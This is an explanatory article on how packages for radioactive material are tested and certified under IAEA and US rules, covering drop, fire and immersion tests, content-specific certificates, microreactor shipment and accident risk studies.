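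In the fire test, flames averaging at least 800 °C surround the whole package for 30 minutes. At the minimum values for how strongly the flames radiate and how well the surface absorbs heat, each square metre takes in about 54 kW at the start, nearly 70 times the strongest sunshine that the IAEA assumes on a package. Engineers may not cool the package afterwards and must let any burning parts burn out. They track temperatures until every part is cooling or settling back to its starting condition, because heat keeps moving inwards after the fire and the seals may be hottest well after it ends.

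The final test is immersion under 15 m of water for 8 hours. Packages designed to carry more than 100,000 A2 must also survive an hour at 200 m without the containment system rupturing. Engineers can apply the equivalent pressure instead of using a deep tank.

### Why one specimen takes all the damage

The same specimen must go through the drop, the puncture and the fire. The fire comes last, and engineers must order the drop and the puncture so that the fire does the most damage.

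The F-294 shows why the same package should go through both the drop and fire tests. Its fire shield keeps out much of the heat when intact, but a 135 cm² hole lets flames reach whatever is behind it. If engineers dropped one package and burned another, both might pass even though a single package would fail after both tests. The IAEA also requires that any thermal protection still work after both the rough-handling tests and the accident drops.

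The immersion test is the exception because engineers may use a fresh specimen for it. A package that would leak only after a crash, a fire and a fall into a river could therefore pass. For fissile loads, where water can help start a chain reaction, the IAEA has separate leakage rules that account for damage to the package.

### What an unyielding target is

After a 9 m fall, a package is moving at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. That is slower than a lorry on a motorway or an express train, but speed alone is a poor measure of a crash's severity.

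The damage to a dropped package depends on how much of the fall's energy goes into it. The IAEA requires a target so rigid that making it more rigid would not significantly increase the damage. Test sites usually use a thick steel plate on a concrete block many times heavier than the package. Engineers call this an unyielding target, and nearly all the energy of the fall goes into deforming the package.

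In a simplified calculation, a package whose ends crumple by 30 cm when it falls 9 m onto an unyielding surface experiences an average force of about 30 times its weight. If the ground also gives way by 30 cm, the package stops over twice the distance and the force halves. To suffer the same damage on that softer ground, the package would have to hit it with twice the energy, at about 68 km/h. If the ground absorbed three-quarters of the energy, the speed would have to be about 96 km/h.

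Soil, tarmac and the bodywork of other vehicles all give way somewhat, especially under a 100-tonne cask. This cushions a light package less, because a thick concrete wall may hardly move when a 50 kg box hits it. No single road speed therefore matches the 9 m drop. Estimating how often real accidents are more severe than the drop takes accident records and models of real surfaces, which the risk studies cover.

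### A release limit for every radionuclide

After the rough-handling tests, a Type B package may lose no more than 10⁻⁶ A2 per hour. After the accident tests, it may lose no more than one A2 in a week, and the dose rate 1 m from its surface may not exceed 10 mSv per hour with the maximum contents inside. That dose rate is 100 times the ordinary limit at 1 m. Someone who stood there for half an hour, the exposure time assumed in the Q system, would receive 5 mSv, a tenth of the dose used to set A1 and A2.

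Stating the limit in A2 lets one rule cover every radionuclide, since the Q system treats one A2 of any of them as about equally harmful. In the week after an accident, a package of caesium-137 may lose 0.5 TBq and a package of plutonium-239 only 0.001 TBq. In normal conditions the same packages may lose 500,000 Bq and 1,000 Bq per hour. At those rates, either package would take 114 years to lose one A2. For mixtures, consignors use the same sum of fractions as for the Type A limit. Krypton-85, a noble gas, is the only radionuclide with its own figure, an accident limit of 100 TBq.

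The choice of a week also fits the Q system reasonably well. If a Type B package loses one A2 evenly over a week, it loses about 0.3% of an A2 every half hour, which is within the Q system's range of 0.1% to 1% for the fraction that becomes airborne. A bystander would then breathe in roughly as much as the person in the Q system does.

But the limit applies to the week's total, so a package that released the whole A2 in the first few minutes would also pass. By the same arithmetic, if all of it were fine enough to inhale, someone in a confined space could receive around 300 times the dose. The actual dose would usually be far lower, because material disperses quickly outdoors and much of what escapes from a damaged package is not fine dust.

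The release limit is the same for every package, but the quality of seal needed to meet it depends on the contents. A package holding 5 TBq of caesium-137 powder contains 10 A2 and could lose a tenth of it in the week, while one holding 500 TBq contains 1000 A2 and could lose only a thousandth. Engineers usually measure how much gas leaks from a package, then use what they know about its contents to calculate how much radioactive material could pass through the same gap. They can avoid most of that calculation by building a package that meets a very strict gas-leakage standard whatever it holds, but this requires better seals.

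A designer can't meet the limits with filters or a mechanical cooling system, since either might stop working after a crash. A Type B(U) package also can't have a pressure relief valve that would release radioactive material during the tests.

### Air crashes: Type C

The IAEA added Type C packages in its 1996 Edition. According to the IAEA's advisory guide, the same edition introduced stricter rules for fissile loads because accidents can be much more severe in the air than on the surface.

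A Type C package goes through two sets of tests. In the first, one specimen undergoes the 9 m drop, the falling plate, the probe and the 60-minute fire, in that order. The probe is a steel bar that narrows to a tip 2.5 cm across. It falls 3 m onto packages lighter than 250 kg, and heavier packages fall 3 m onto it. In the second set, the package hits an unyielding target at 90 m/s (324 km/h), with 46 times the energy it has in the 9 m drop.

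Type C packages must meet the same pass criteria as Type B packages, although they may carry far more. They must also meet these criteria when buried in soil that conducts heat poorly, because a package buried by an impact cannot easily shed the heat its contents produce.

Engineers may use separate specimens for the two sets of tests. A Type C package therefore never has to survive the long fire after hitting a target at 90 m/s, even though an aircraft crash can easily involve both. This is the weakest point in the sequence, and it is hard to see a safety reason for it, since the IAEA requires cumulative damage testing for Type B packages.

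The United States is stricter about plutonium carried by air. Under the federal rule, published online by FindLaw, engineers must put a package through physical tests in a fixed order to find their cumulative effect. They begin with an impact at 129 m/s, which has about twice the energy of the Type C impact, and then apply a load of 31,800 kg to the package.

A US law known as the Murkowski Amendment goes further. It requires a real drop test of any package it covers, followed by either the crash of a cargo aircraft fully loaded with the packages or other tests that exceed the stresses of the worst accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says its contractor at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began devising a test by working out what had happened in severe crashes, including that of PSA Flight 1771, an airliner that crashed in California in 1987.

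### Tests for special form

A capsule that qualifies as special form has its own four tests:

- It falls 9 m onto an unyielding target.
- It takes a blow from a 1.4 kg steel bar dropped from 1 m while it rests on a sheet of lead.
- If it is long and thin, engineers clamp one half of it and strike the free end with the same force.
- Engineers heat it to 800 °C in air and hold it there for 10 minutes.

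The test sample may not break, shatter, melt or disperse. After each test, engineers check for leaks. They can do this by warming the capsule in water at 50 °C for four hours, leaving it in damp air for a week and warming it in water again. No more than 2 kBq may get into the water. A solid with no capsule soaks for a week beforehand, which gives soluble material more time to dissolve.

This pass mark is a fixed activity rather than a fraction of A2, so it is stricter for some radionuclides than for others. The 2 kBq limit is two millionths of an A2 for plutonium-239 and four billionths for caesium-137. The allowance is more generous for plutonium-239, but both fractions are so small that the difference hardly affects safety.

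The capsule tests matter more now that the A1 for plutonium-239 has risen to 40 TBq. The Type A box around the capsule is not fire tested, so the capsule has to survive a fire on its own. The capsule's 10-minute test is not directly comparable to the half-hour test for a Type B package, because the capsule itself must reach 800 °C, whereas the inside of a Type B package stays much cooler than the flames around it.

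Engineers may use a new capsule for each test, which is a real weakness. An impact could thin or crack a capsule without causing a leak, and the tests would not reveal whether that damaged capsule would fail when heated.

### Where the figures came from

The United Nations Economic and Social Council asked the IAEA in 1959 to draft transport rules for radioactive material, and the first edition followed in 1961, according to WNTI's *Radioactive Materials Transport* (2006). The council wanted the rules to be consistent with the system its experts were building for all dangerous goods. The 9 m drop and 800 °C fire tests date from the 1960s, and the IAEA added the crush test in 1985.

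Unlike A2, these figures were not calculated from a tolerable dose. The 9 m drop is close to 30 feet, the height in the American rules, and 800 °C is a round number for the temperature of a fuel fire. They look like engineers' judgements of what a severe accident involves. The IAEA advisory guide acknowledges that the regulations draw on research and experience but also contain value judgements about how to weigh different risks and balance them against benefits.

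The main advantage of a conventional test is that laboratories in Japan and France can both drop a package 9 m onto a rigid target and get comparable results, which they could not do with "a serious motorway accident". The disadvantage is that passing does not establish the probability that a package would survive a real crash. That has to be estimated separately, by comparing the tests with accidents.

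### Models and calculations in place of tests

A designer does not have to test a full-size package. The IAEA accepts four kinds of evidence, alone or in combination: tests on prototypes or samples, earlier results for a sufficiently similar design, tests on scale models, and calculation or reasoned argument. Calculations count only if the designer can show that the method and inputs are reliable or conservative. A designer may use scale models where engineering experience shows that they give suitable results, but may have to adjust the test, for example by using a thinner bar.

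Scale models work well for impacts. A half-size model of a 100-tonne cask weighs 12.5 tonnes. Dropped from the same 9 m height as the full-size cask, it hits the target at the same speed. If it is made of the same materials, its walls undergo roughly the same stresses. It stops in half the distance, so its deceleration is twice as high and lasts half as long, but engineers can correct for this.

Fire is harder to scale because the time heat takes to cross a wall grows with the square of the wall's thickness. Heat crosses the wall of a half-size model in a quarter of the time, so 30 minutes in the fire would be like two hours for the real cask. Seals are also hard to scale because a scratch or a speck of dirt does not shrink with the model. Designers of large casks therefore often drop-test a scale model, calculate the effect of the fire and test the seals at full size.

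Whichever method they choose, engineers have to specify what the package will hold. In physical tests, the dummy contents must imitate the expected range of real contents as closely as practicable. A heavy load that can slide and strike the lid from the inside tests the package differently from a light one packed tightly. The dummy contents don't have to be radioactive, but they need the real material's weight, shape and stiffness. For the fire test, engineers also need to know how much heat the real material gives off.

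### Crashing and burning full-size casks

In the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States went well beyond the regulatory tests by crashing real vehicles loaded with old spent-fuel casks, the heavy Type B packages that carry used reactor fuel. They first calculated the damage they expected, then crashed one-eighth-scale models, and finally crashed the full-size vehicles.

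| Test | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| Lorry carrying a cask hits a massive concrete wall | 100 km/h |
| Second lorry and cask hit the same kind of wall | 135 km/h |
| Locomotive hits a cask on a lorry trailer, as at a level crossing | 130 km/h |
| Rail wagon carrying a cask hits a concrete wall | 130 km/h |

The crashes wrecked the vehicles, but the casks were only dented and remained structurally intact because the crumpling vehicles absorbed much of the energy. The engineers then put the rail cask in a jet-fuel fire for about 90 minutes or more, at least three times as long as the regulatory fire. Its lead shielding melted, and some of the lead escaped through a crack in the outer steel shell. The cask lost some protection against direct radiation, but only after much longer in the fire than the test requires.

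The best-known demonstration took place in England on 17 July 1984. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the nuclear power stations of England and Wales, crashed a driverless locomotive and three coaches into a fuel flask at about 160 km/h. The flask, a thick-walled steel box weighing about 50 tonnes, lay across the track, positioned to expose its lid to the impact. The collision destroyed the locomotive. The flask had surface damage and lost well under 1% of its internal pressure.

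The train was going more than three times as fast as a package after a 9 m fall, but the 9 m drop test of the same type of flask, carried out earlier that year, was probably at least as demanding a test. In the crash, the locomotive crumpled and the flask was free to move along the track. Both effects took up energy that the flask would have had to absorb if it had hit an unyielding target. The crash was excellent publicity, and it did show that the flask could withstand a kind of collision that people feared.

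Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM) has concentrated on the regulatory drops, using some of the heaviest specimens anywhere. In 2004 its engineers dropped a full-size cask of about 180 tonnes from 9 m at their test site south of Berlin. The crushable caps on its ends, called impact limiters, took most of the damage, and the cask stayed leaktight.

BAM's engineers also tested a cask in an accident that the regulations don't cover. In 1999 they set a fire around a railway tank wagon of propane standing next to a full-size CASTOR cask, a German design with thick iron walls. The tank burst and the explosion threw the cask several metres, but its lids remained leaktight. This partly answers the worry that the IAEA's tests leave out explosions, at least for a very heavy cask. It is weak evidence that a small Type B package of a few hundred kilograms would survive,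 because the same blast would throw it much further.

These experiments can test engineers' predictions. If the calculated damage matches the measured damage in a few very different crashes, there is good reason to trust the same method for crashes nobody has staged. Sandia designed its programme around that comparison, and its engineers concluded that calculation and scale models were both sound ways to study such accidents. This makes the Sandia tests more useful as evidence than the British one, even though the British flask looked more impressive afterwards.

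The crash tests can't show how often a cask would fail. On their own, four successes in four crashes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 50%. Nobody is going to destroy the hundreds of casks it would take to bring that figure down to 1%, so confidence has to come from understanding how the cask deforms and how much margin it has left.

The results also apply mainly to the design tested. A solid steel flask has no lead to melt, so engineers can learn little from its fire test about a cask with lead shielding. Test crews also prepare their casks carefully, and before a regulatory test engineers must inspect the specimen and record any defects or departures from the design. A cask in service may be 20 years old, and a tired worker may have closed it. The crash tests don't show how a cask with a worn seal or a loose lid bolt would perform.

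## Where the contents still decide the approval

The IAEA calls the box, with its seals and shielding, the packaging. A package is "the complete product of the packing operation", meaning the packaging and its contents, so a regulator who approves a package design approves both together. The contents matter less for a Type A package than this definition suggests, but they matter a great deal for a Type B package.

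### Type A packages and their makers

The IAEA requires no approval for an ordinary Type A design, but requires it if the package will carry fissile material or uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound that enrichment plants work with.

The Model 650L source changer, a shielded container in which technicians swap worn-out radioactive sources for fresh ones, can carry a Type A load on its manufacturer's own certification but needs the approval of two government agencies to carry more. The manufacturer, QSA Global, which makes equipment for photographing welds with gamma rays, certifies that the "package and contents" meet the Type A rules, keeps the test records and shows them to regulators on request. For larger loads, the 650L has a government certificate as a Type B(U) package, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Certificate USA/9269/B(U), Revision 15*, which takes its permitted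 contents from a certificate issued by the NRC.

Even a maker's own certificate can be specific about contents. QSA Global's certificate for one Type A container lists the model numbers of the sealed sources the container may carry and a maximum activity for each radionuclide. The maximum for iridium-192 is 1 TBq, which is its A1. The company presumably names particular sources because each one has to fit the container and its lock, and the shielding has to suit the radiation it emits.

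Shielding is the main reason one Type A box cannot replace another. An unshielded A2 of cobalt-60 gives a dose rate of about 90 mSv per hour at one metre, roughly 900 times the ordinary limit for a package. An A2 of plutonium-239 needs hardly any shielding, so a light box could lawfully carry it, but the same box would exceed the dose-rate limit with a small fraction of an A2 of cobalt-60.

Before each shipment, someone, in practice the consignor, also has to check that the package holds only the radionuclides specified for its design, in the specified physical and chemical form. The IAEA exempts only excepted packages from this check. The contents limit for a Type A package is generic, but the consignor still has to keep to the specification for that package's contents.

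### Contents that bring in extra tests

The test conditions are fixed, but the contents help to decide which tests apply.

| Contents | What changes |
|---|---|
| Liquid in a Type A package | A 9 m drop and a 1.7 m fall of the steel bar (or the harsher of the two), room for the liquid to expand, and either absorbent material or a second containment layer |
| Gas in a Type A package, except tritium and noble gases | The same drop and bar tests |
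| More than 1000 A2, not in special form, in a light Type B package | A falling plate replaces the 9 m drop |
| More than 100,000 A2 in a Type B package | An hour under 200 m of water |
| 0.1 kg or more of uranium hexafluoride | A pressure test, a drop, a 30-minute fire and approval of the design |
| Fissile material | An assessment of the risk of a chain reaction, and usually approval of the design |

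Two loads within the same activity limit can need different packages. Caesium-137 has the same A2 as a powder and as a solution, so 0.3 TBq of either fits within the Type A limit. But the solution needs a package that has passed harsher tests and has a second safeguard against leaks, such as enough absorbent to soak up twice the liquid's volume.

Contents can trigger stricter requirements for reasons other than radioactivity, as uranium hexafluoride does. Natural uranium has an unlimited A2, so on that measure alone the compound would need very little protection. But it reacts with moisture in the air to release highly toxic hydrogen fluoride, and a sealed cylinder of it can burst in a fire. The IAEA therefore requires a fire test, but a cylinder holding 9 tonnes or more can be exempted if every country on the route agrees.

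### Heat, gas and radiation from inside

Large amounts of radioactive material heat their own package. By a simple energy calculation, 5 TBq of caesium-137 gives off less than a watt of heat, and 500 TBq about 65 watts. The designer of a Type B package has to show that it would keep its containment and shielding if left unattended for a week in sunshine, with an air temperature of 38 °C. The IAEA is concerned that heat could melt or deform the contents, crack or melt the shielding, or speed up corrosion where there is moisture.

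Heat from the contents also affects the fire test, because engineers have to start from the temperature the package reaches with its hottest permitted contents or allow for the difference in their calculations. Two identical casks approved for different contents can therefore enter the same 800 °C fire with their seals at different temperatures. There is also a limit for ordinary handling, when no surface that people can touch may exceed 50 °C in the shade unless the consignor has sole use of the vehicle.

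Some contents produce gas because radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen and breaks down plastics, and the gas raises the pressure in a sealed vessel. Designers of Type A packages and above have to take this into account. For a Type B(U) package, they calculate the highest pressure that would develop over a year without venting or cooling, which may not exceed 700 kPa (about seven atmospheres) above atmospheric pressure. A dry metal source and a damp sludge of the same activity could produce very different pressures.

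The result of the accident tests also depends on the contents, because engineers judge the shielding with the maximum load inside. A cask whose lead has slumped in the fire test may pass with a weak source and fail with a strong one, so engineers need to know what it will carry before they can say whether it has passed.

### Fissile material

Activity is a poor guide to the risk of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the mass, shape and enrichment of the fissile material and on whether there is water around it to slow the neutrons. The IAEA therefore requires a separate assessment in which designers consider, for example, what happens if water leaks in or the contents shift after a crash. Either the regulations or the certificate specifies the permitted contents.

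If designers do not know a property of the material, such as its density, they must assume the value that brings it closest to a chain reaction. They may use the actual composition of spent reactor fuel, but someone must then measure the fuel before shipment to confirm that the composition they assumed was cautious.

Neutrons from one package can also enter the next, so designers find a number N such that five times N undamaged packages, or twice N damaged ones, could not sustain a chain reaction when stacked together. The criticality safety index is 50 divided by N, and the consignor puts it on the label. If the indices in one vehicle total more than 50, the shipment needs approval from every country on its route.

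For small quantities, a formula replaces the assessment. A package at least 10 cm across may hold up to 34 g of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to no more than 5%, or 18 g at any enrichment, provided the package contains little beryllium, graphite or similar material. Much as with the Type A limit, these amounts are small enough that the design doesn't need approval on account of the fissile material.

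### One Type B certificate in detail

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Competent Authority Certification for a Type B(U) Radioactive Materials Package Design*, issued in March 2026, covers the Croft 3979A, a stainless steel keg that carries radionuclides for medicine and research. The keg is about 48 cm high and weighs up to 65 kg. Inside it, cork surrounds a lead-lined containment vessel, which holds one of three shielding inserts, two of tungsten and one of steel. The NRC reviewed the design, and the Department of Transportation, as the competent authority, endorsed the NRC's certificate for international use.

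The certificate fixes the design down to the revision letter of each drawing. It also fixes the contents:

- Solids must have a melting point above 250 °C.
- The contents may not give off more than 10 watts of heat.
- The radioactive material may weigh at most 30 g, 200 g or 800 g, depending on the insert.
- Each listed radionuclide has its own maximum activity in each insert.
- For mixtures, the fractions of each maximum may not add up to more than 1.

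Here are five of the radionuclides, with activities in TBq.

| Radionuclide | A2 | Small tungsten insert | Larger tungsten insert | Steel insert | What appears to set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.4 | 0.00228 | 0.00153 | 0.000368 | Shielding |
| Caesium-137 | 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.0709 | 0.00585 | Shielding |
| Lutetium-177 | 0.8 | 343 | 343 | 343 | Heat |
| Iodine-129 | 0.5 | 0.000195 | 0.0013 | 0.0052 | Mass |
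| Americium-241 | 0.002 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 11.3 | Mass, then heat |

The certificate gives no reasons for these figures, but most of them can be explained by arithmetic. Each decay of lutetium-177, a cancer treatment, releases about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, so 343 TBq gives off 10 watts, which is the heat limit. Iodine-129 decays so slowly that a gram of it has an activity of only 6.5 millionths of a TBq, and its three limits are the activities of 30, 200 and 800 grams. Cobalt-60 at its limit weighs far less than a milligram and gives off about a thousandth of a watt, so its limit must be set by the radiation that gets through the walls.

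In the steel insert, the package may therefore hold nearly a million times as much lutetium as cobalt. Its cobalt limit is lower than the limit for an excepted package, which is 0.0004 TBq for an ordinary solid, though an excepted package would need a great deal of lead to carry that much. A Type B package is not always allowed to carry more of a given radionuclide than a Type A package.

A2 does not seem to set any of the five limits, but it determines which tests apply. Going by the certificate's dimensions, the keg is slightly less dense than water, and its 11.3 TBq of americium-241 is thousands of A2. Under the IAEA's rules, a keg of that density and load must undergo the falling-plate test instead of the 9 m drop. If its makers had limited the contents to less than 1000 A2 of every radionuclide, the 9 m drop would have been enough.

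When A2 is recalculated, a package can need an additional test even though neither the package nor its contents have changed. The certificate, which refers to the 2018 Edition, allows up to 560 TBq of lead-210 in the larger tungsten insert. That is about 11,000 A2 under the 2018 Edition, which sets A2 for lead-210 at 0.05 TBq. The 2025 Edition lowers it to 0.003 TBq, so the same load is about 187,000 A2, which is over the threshold for the test under 200 m of water.

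Other certificates attach different conditions to different forms of material. For one package, the U.S. Department of Transportation requires material that is not in special form to travel in a leakproof insert whose seal is tested before use, and to give off no more than 6.1 watts.

### Adding contents to a certificate

In the United States, an applicant must state the identity and maximum activity of the radioactive contents, their chemical and physical form, their weight, the heat they give off and the highest pressure they will produce. *Meeting Regulatory Requirements* (Ammerman, 2007), a set of Sandia training slides, lists these items alongside the evidence that the package meets the standards. To carry new contents, the certificate holder sends the NRC a supplement to the application, and the NRC issues a revised certificate if it is satisfied.

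Croft applied in 2009, and the NRC's current certificate lists 14 supplements since then, the latest dated 3 February 2026. The NRC issued Revision 6 on 25 February. Croft petitioned the Department of Transportation on 3 March and received its endorsement on 11 March. Users could continue to follow Revision 5 until the end of April.

Revision 6 includes a small generic limit in an otherwise specific certificate. It lets the keg carry activation products that the certificate's tables do not list, as long as they total no more than a quarter of an A2 and the load meets every other condition. Activation products are radionuclides that form when a reactor's neutrons strike a sample, often because of traces of other elements in it. An earlier version of the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance for Radioactive Material Packages* for the same keg has no such allowance, so one unlisted impurity could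 have kept a sample out of the package.

Adding contents does not necessarily require dropping the keg again, because earlier results and calculations can count as evidence. If the new material is no heavier or hotter than the old and produces no more gas, the old drop and fire results should still apply, and the remaining work is mainly a shielding calculation. If it exceeds the old contents in one of these ways, the applicant has to revisit that part of the evidence. Fixed tests therefore make a new approval much less work than the first, though the applicant still needs one.

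### When a load cannot meet the standard rules

Loads that do not fit any approved package can be shipped under special arrangement. The competent authority may approve a single consignment or a planned series if it is satisfied that meeting the ordinary rules is impracticable. The IAEA requires overall safety to be at least equal to what full compliance would have given. Each country the load enters has to agree, whatever the package type.

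The applicant must say which rules the shipment breaks and why, and which special precautions will make up for this. The certificate then names the permitted contents and describes those precautions. A similar route exists for contaminated solid objects too large for any package. The applicant needs a transport plan and must show that packaging the object or cutting it up is not feasible.

Ammerman describes two versions in the American rules. In one, the NRC may accept different test conditions if the shipper's controls make the shipment equally safe. The other allows a special authorisation for a one-time shipment.

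The Trojan reactor vessel is the best-known American precedent. In 1998 the NRC let Portland General Electric ship it for disposal after evaluating a 3.66 m horizontal drop instead of the usual 9 m drop at the most damaging angle. *Risk-Informed Methodology for a Future Transportable TRISO-Based Micro-Reactor Package Application* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, reports that the company showed the vessel would meet the normal limits on release and dose rate after the smaller drop. The company also calculated that the chance of a more damaging accident was below one in a million. The approval covered one trip on a specified route under specified controls, so it is weak evidence about reactor vessels in general.

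### Microreactors

Microreactors are a harder case. These very small nuclear reactors hold perhaps 1% or less of the radioactive material in a large power station, and some designers want to move them by road with the fuel inside. After a microreactor has run, its fuel contains enough radioactive material to need a Type B package, and the reactor module itself would have to serve as that package.

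In *FY2026 Microreactor Transportation Activities*, Maheras, Adkins and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that a fuelled microreactor could meet all of the American packaging rules. Furstenau attributes the difficulty in the US Department of Defense's designs to the need for a module that is light enough to move and ready to travel soon after shutdown, when its fuel is most radioactive. The module would probably need an exemption from the 9 m drop test, the limits on release and dose rate afterwards, or both.

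Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a risk-based alternative for the Department of Defense. Analysts choose a set of accidents severe enough to represent all the others. They estimate how often each would happen, how badly it would damage the module, and what dose workers and the public would receive. They plot each accident's frequency against its dose and compare the points with a guideline that tolerates higher doses only at lower frequencies. They must also test how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions. They use the results to identify where the shipment needs extra precautions, called compensatory measures.

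This is a bigger departure than the Trojan case, where the vessel still had to meet the usual release and dose-rate limits after an easier test. When Furstenau wrote, the NRC had never granted an exemption from those limits. His staff nevertheless found the method consistent with the Commission's policy, and found the method's guidelines mostly stricter than those for other nuclear activities.

The main argument for the method is that the standard tests don't depend on how a package travels. A design that will make one escorted journey a year has to survive the same fall as one that makes hundreds. The argument against it is that the risk calculation depends on many estimates, such as how often lorries crash, that a drop test doesn't need. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pressed its staff on "cliff edge" effects, where a slightly worse accident causes a much larger release.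 The laboratory's worked example used a hypothetical route and engineering judgement about the damage, so the NRC endorsed the method but not the numbers. The method covers only reactors that travel by road at most once a year and use TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny particles, each sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic.

The method has not yet led to an approved package. The Defense Department stopped work on the transport application for Project Pele, the demonstration reactor the method was developed for, though it still wanted the endorsement for later designs. Furstenau reported that no other developer planned to use the method. Some preferred to propose different test conditions while still meeting the usual limits on release and dose rate.

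Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Development and Demonstration of a Risk Assessment Approach* (2024) describes the approach for highway shipment. The laboratory has since begun work on shipment by sea and submitted a scoping study to the NRC in March 2026. The NRC's *Acceptance of the Scoping Study to Demonstrate Viability of a Risk Assessment* says that the agency accepted the study for detailed review in June and expected to finish by December 2026. Acceptance means that the study contains enough information to review, but the NRC could still reject the approach.

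### How much is independent of the contents

The claim that regulators certify packages independently of their contents is true of the test conditions. Regulators don't lower the 9 m drop or change the fire temperature for a less dangerous load, although the contents decide whether some of the tests apply. The claim is also true of A2 as a unit of hazard and of the cap on Type A contents.

A regulator approves a Type B or Type C package only for listed contents, based on evidence about their heat, weight, gas and radiation. A keg that has passed every test with lutetium has no general permission to carry cobalt. Approval to transport a microreactor could also depend on the route and the number of trips.

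The IAEA lets people ship some loads without a regulator's approval of the contents, under the Type A cap, the formula for fissile material and the default values for unidentified loads. It compensates by keeping these limits low. Once a load is too large for limits like these, a regulator has to know what is inside.

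## Accident studies and records of real shipments

The tests and the certificate of approval don't show how likely a package is to survive a real crash. Since 1977 the NRC has published four large studies that estimate this, and several countries keep records of what has happened to packages in transit.

### The 1977 assessment

The NRC's *Final Environmental Statement on the Transportation of Radioactive Material* (1977), usually called NUREG-0170, estimated the harm from all radioactive shipments in the United States, from hospital supplies to spent fuel. It sorted accidents into eight grades of severity. According to Cook and Sprung's *Reexamination of Spent Fuel Shipment Risk Estimates* (2000), NRC staff relied largely on expert judgement because little was known about how packages respond to accidents. In the staff's first model, a package leaks nothing in accidents no more severe than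 the regulatory tests and fails catastrophically in worse ones. In the second, the leak grows gradually with accident severity.

The staff estimated that 91% of lorry accidents and 80% of rail accidents involving spent fuel would cause no radiological hazard. For all materials together, they expected accidents to cause about one latent cancer death (a death from cancer years after exposure) in 200 years of shipping at 1975 rates. Shipments in which nothing went wrong would cause about 1.2 such deaths a year, because every package gives off some radiation.

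The worst case was a large release of plutonium or polonium in a crowded city. The staff expected one early death and as many as 150 later cancer deaths. They also expected up to 60 people to receive doses high enough to damage the heart and lungs, in some cases fatally. They put the probability at no more than 3 in a billion per year.

Some NRC staff objected that the assessment was too pessimistic, and more so about some materials than others, so it might have ranked the wrong shipments as the most dangerous. The authors accepted that the assumptions were uneven but thought them good enough to show that accidents mattered much less than routine exposure. That seems right, since less pessimistic assumptions would only strengthen the conclusion.

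### The Modal Study

In 1987, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replaced much of that judgement with engineering calculations, though only for spent fuel. *Transporting Spent Fuel* (Lahs, 1987) summarises the laboratory's report, known as the Modal Study, for the NRC. The engineers used records of lorry and train accidents that had caused death, injury or significant damage, and surveyed hundreds of miles of motorway to estimate how often a vehicle might hit something as hard as a bridge column or bare rock. They then calculated what each kind of accident would do to a cask.

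Of every 1,000 such lorry accidents, about 950 involve only things that are soft compared with a cask, such as cars. Another 44 are too slow or too glancing to damage the cask, and any fire in these 994 accidents would be too small, too cool or too short to damage it. The engineers treated a square impact below 48 km/h as harmless because a cask reaches that speed in the 9 m drop that every cask has to survive. The result for trains was also 994 in 1,000.

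In about four of the other six accidents, the cask would leak less than the regulations allow after the accident tests. In the remaining two, it could leak two or three times the limit. About 1 lorry accident in 100,000 and 1 rail accident in 10,000 would extensively damage the cask and fuel. The engineers found no recorded accident this severe, so they had to guess how much would be released. They estimated about 20 times the limit for a square impact on a hard surface at over 120 km/h. They judged the overall risk from spent fuel accidents to be less than a third of the 1977 estimate of 0.0004 cancer deaths a year.

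They also calculated how a cask that only just met the regulations would have fared in four real accidents. Two falls from bridges about 20 m high would not have significantly damaged it. A petrol tanker burned for 2 hours 42 minutes in California's Caldecott Tunnel in 1982, and that fire would have heated the cask's lead shielding to about 260 °C, below its melting point. The train fire at Livingston, Louisiana, in the same year lasted several days and could have melted the lead.

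A published critique, *Nuclear waste shipping container response to severe accident conditions*, called the study an improvement on earlier work but rejected its results, arguing that the engineers had not realistically simulated a cask, the worst conditions it might meet, or the damage to the fuel inside. The criticism was fair, because the engineers inferred leaks from strain and heat in the cask's walls, while a real leak would probably begin at the lid.

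### The 2000 study

Sandia's next study, *Reexamination of Spent Fuel Shipment Risk Estimates* (Sprung, Ammerman and colleagues, 2000), addressed part of that objection. It used three-dimensional models of four generic casks, including their lid bolts and seals. Cook and Sprung's paper summarizes the same work.

The modellers crashed each virtual cask into an unyielding surface at several speeds. To find the equivalent speed on rock or soil, they added the energy that the softer surface would have absorbed. They then calculated the release in steps:

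share released = share of fuel rods that break × share of material that leaves a broken rod × share of that material that gets out of the cask

Cook and Sprung combined 19 kinds of lorry accident and 21 kinds of train accident with 200 representative routes for each mode. More than 99.99% of accidents released nothing. They also ran the older studies' release estimates through the same computer program so that the results can be compared. The table gives the average accident dose per shipment, added up over everyone exposed, in person-millisieverts. One person-millisievert could be 1 mSv to one person or 0.001 mSv to each of 1,000 people.

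| Source of the release estimates | Lorry | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, first model | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1977, second model | 0.0077 | 0.0049 |
| Modal Study, 1987 | 0.0013 | 0.019 |
| Sandia, 2000 | 0.000008 | 0.000094 |

For lorries, the estimate fell at every step, by a factor of about 16,000 in total. For rail, the Modal Study's releases give about four times the dose of the second 1977 model, which seems to conflict with the study's claim to have found a lower risk. The two doses are not strictly comparable, because the 1977 figures include only inhalation.

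Both later studies found that the worst accidents could release more than the 1977 staff had assumed, but that such accidents were far less likely. Someone concerned mainly with the worst case could reasonably find the 2000 study less reassuring than its averages.

Routine exposure still dominated. An uneventful lorry shipment gave a total dose of about 0.44 person-millisieverts, some 50,000 times the average from accidents.

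### The 2014 study

The NRC's *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (NUREG-2125, 2014) modelled three casks that the NRC had certified. According to Weiner and Ammerman, who wrote about the study at Sandia, 99.95% of vehicle accidents are less severe than the regulatory accident conditions. The NRC's analysts estimated the chance that an accident would release radioactive material at about one in a billion.

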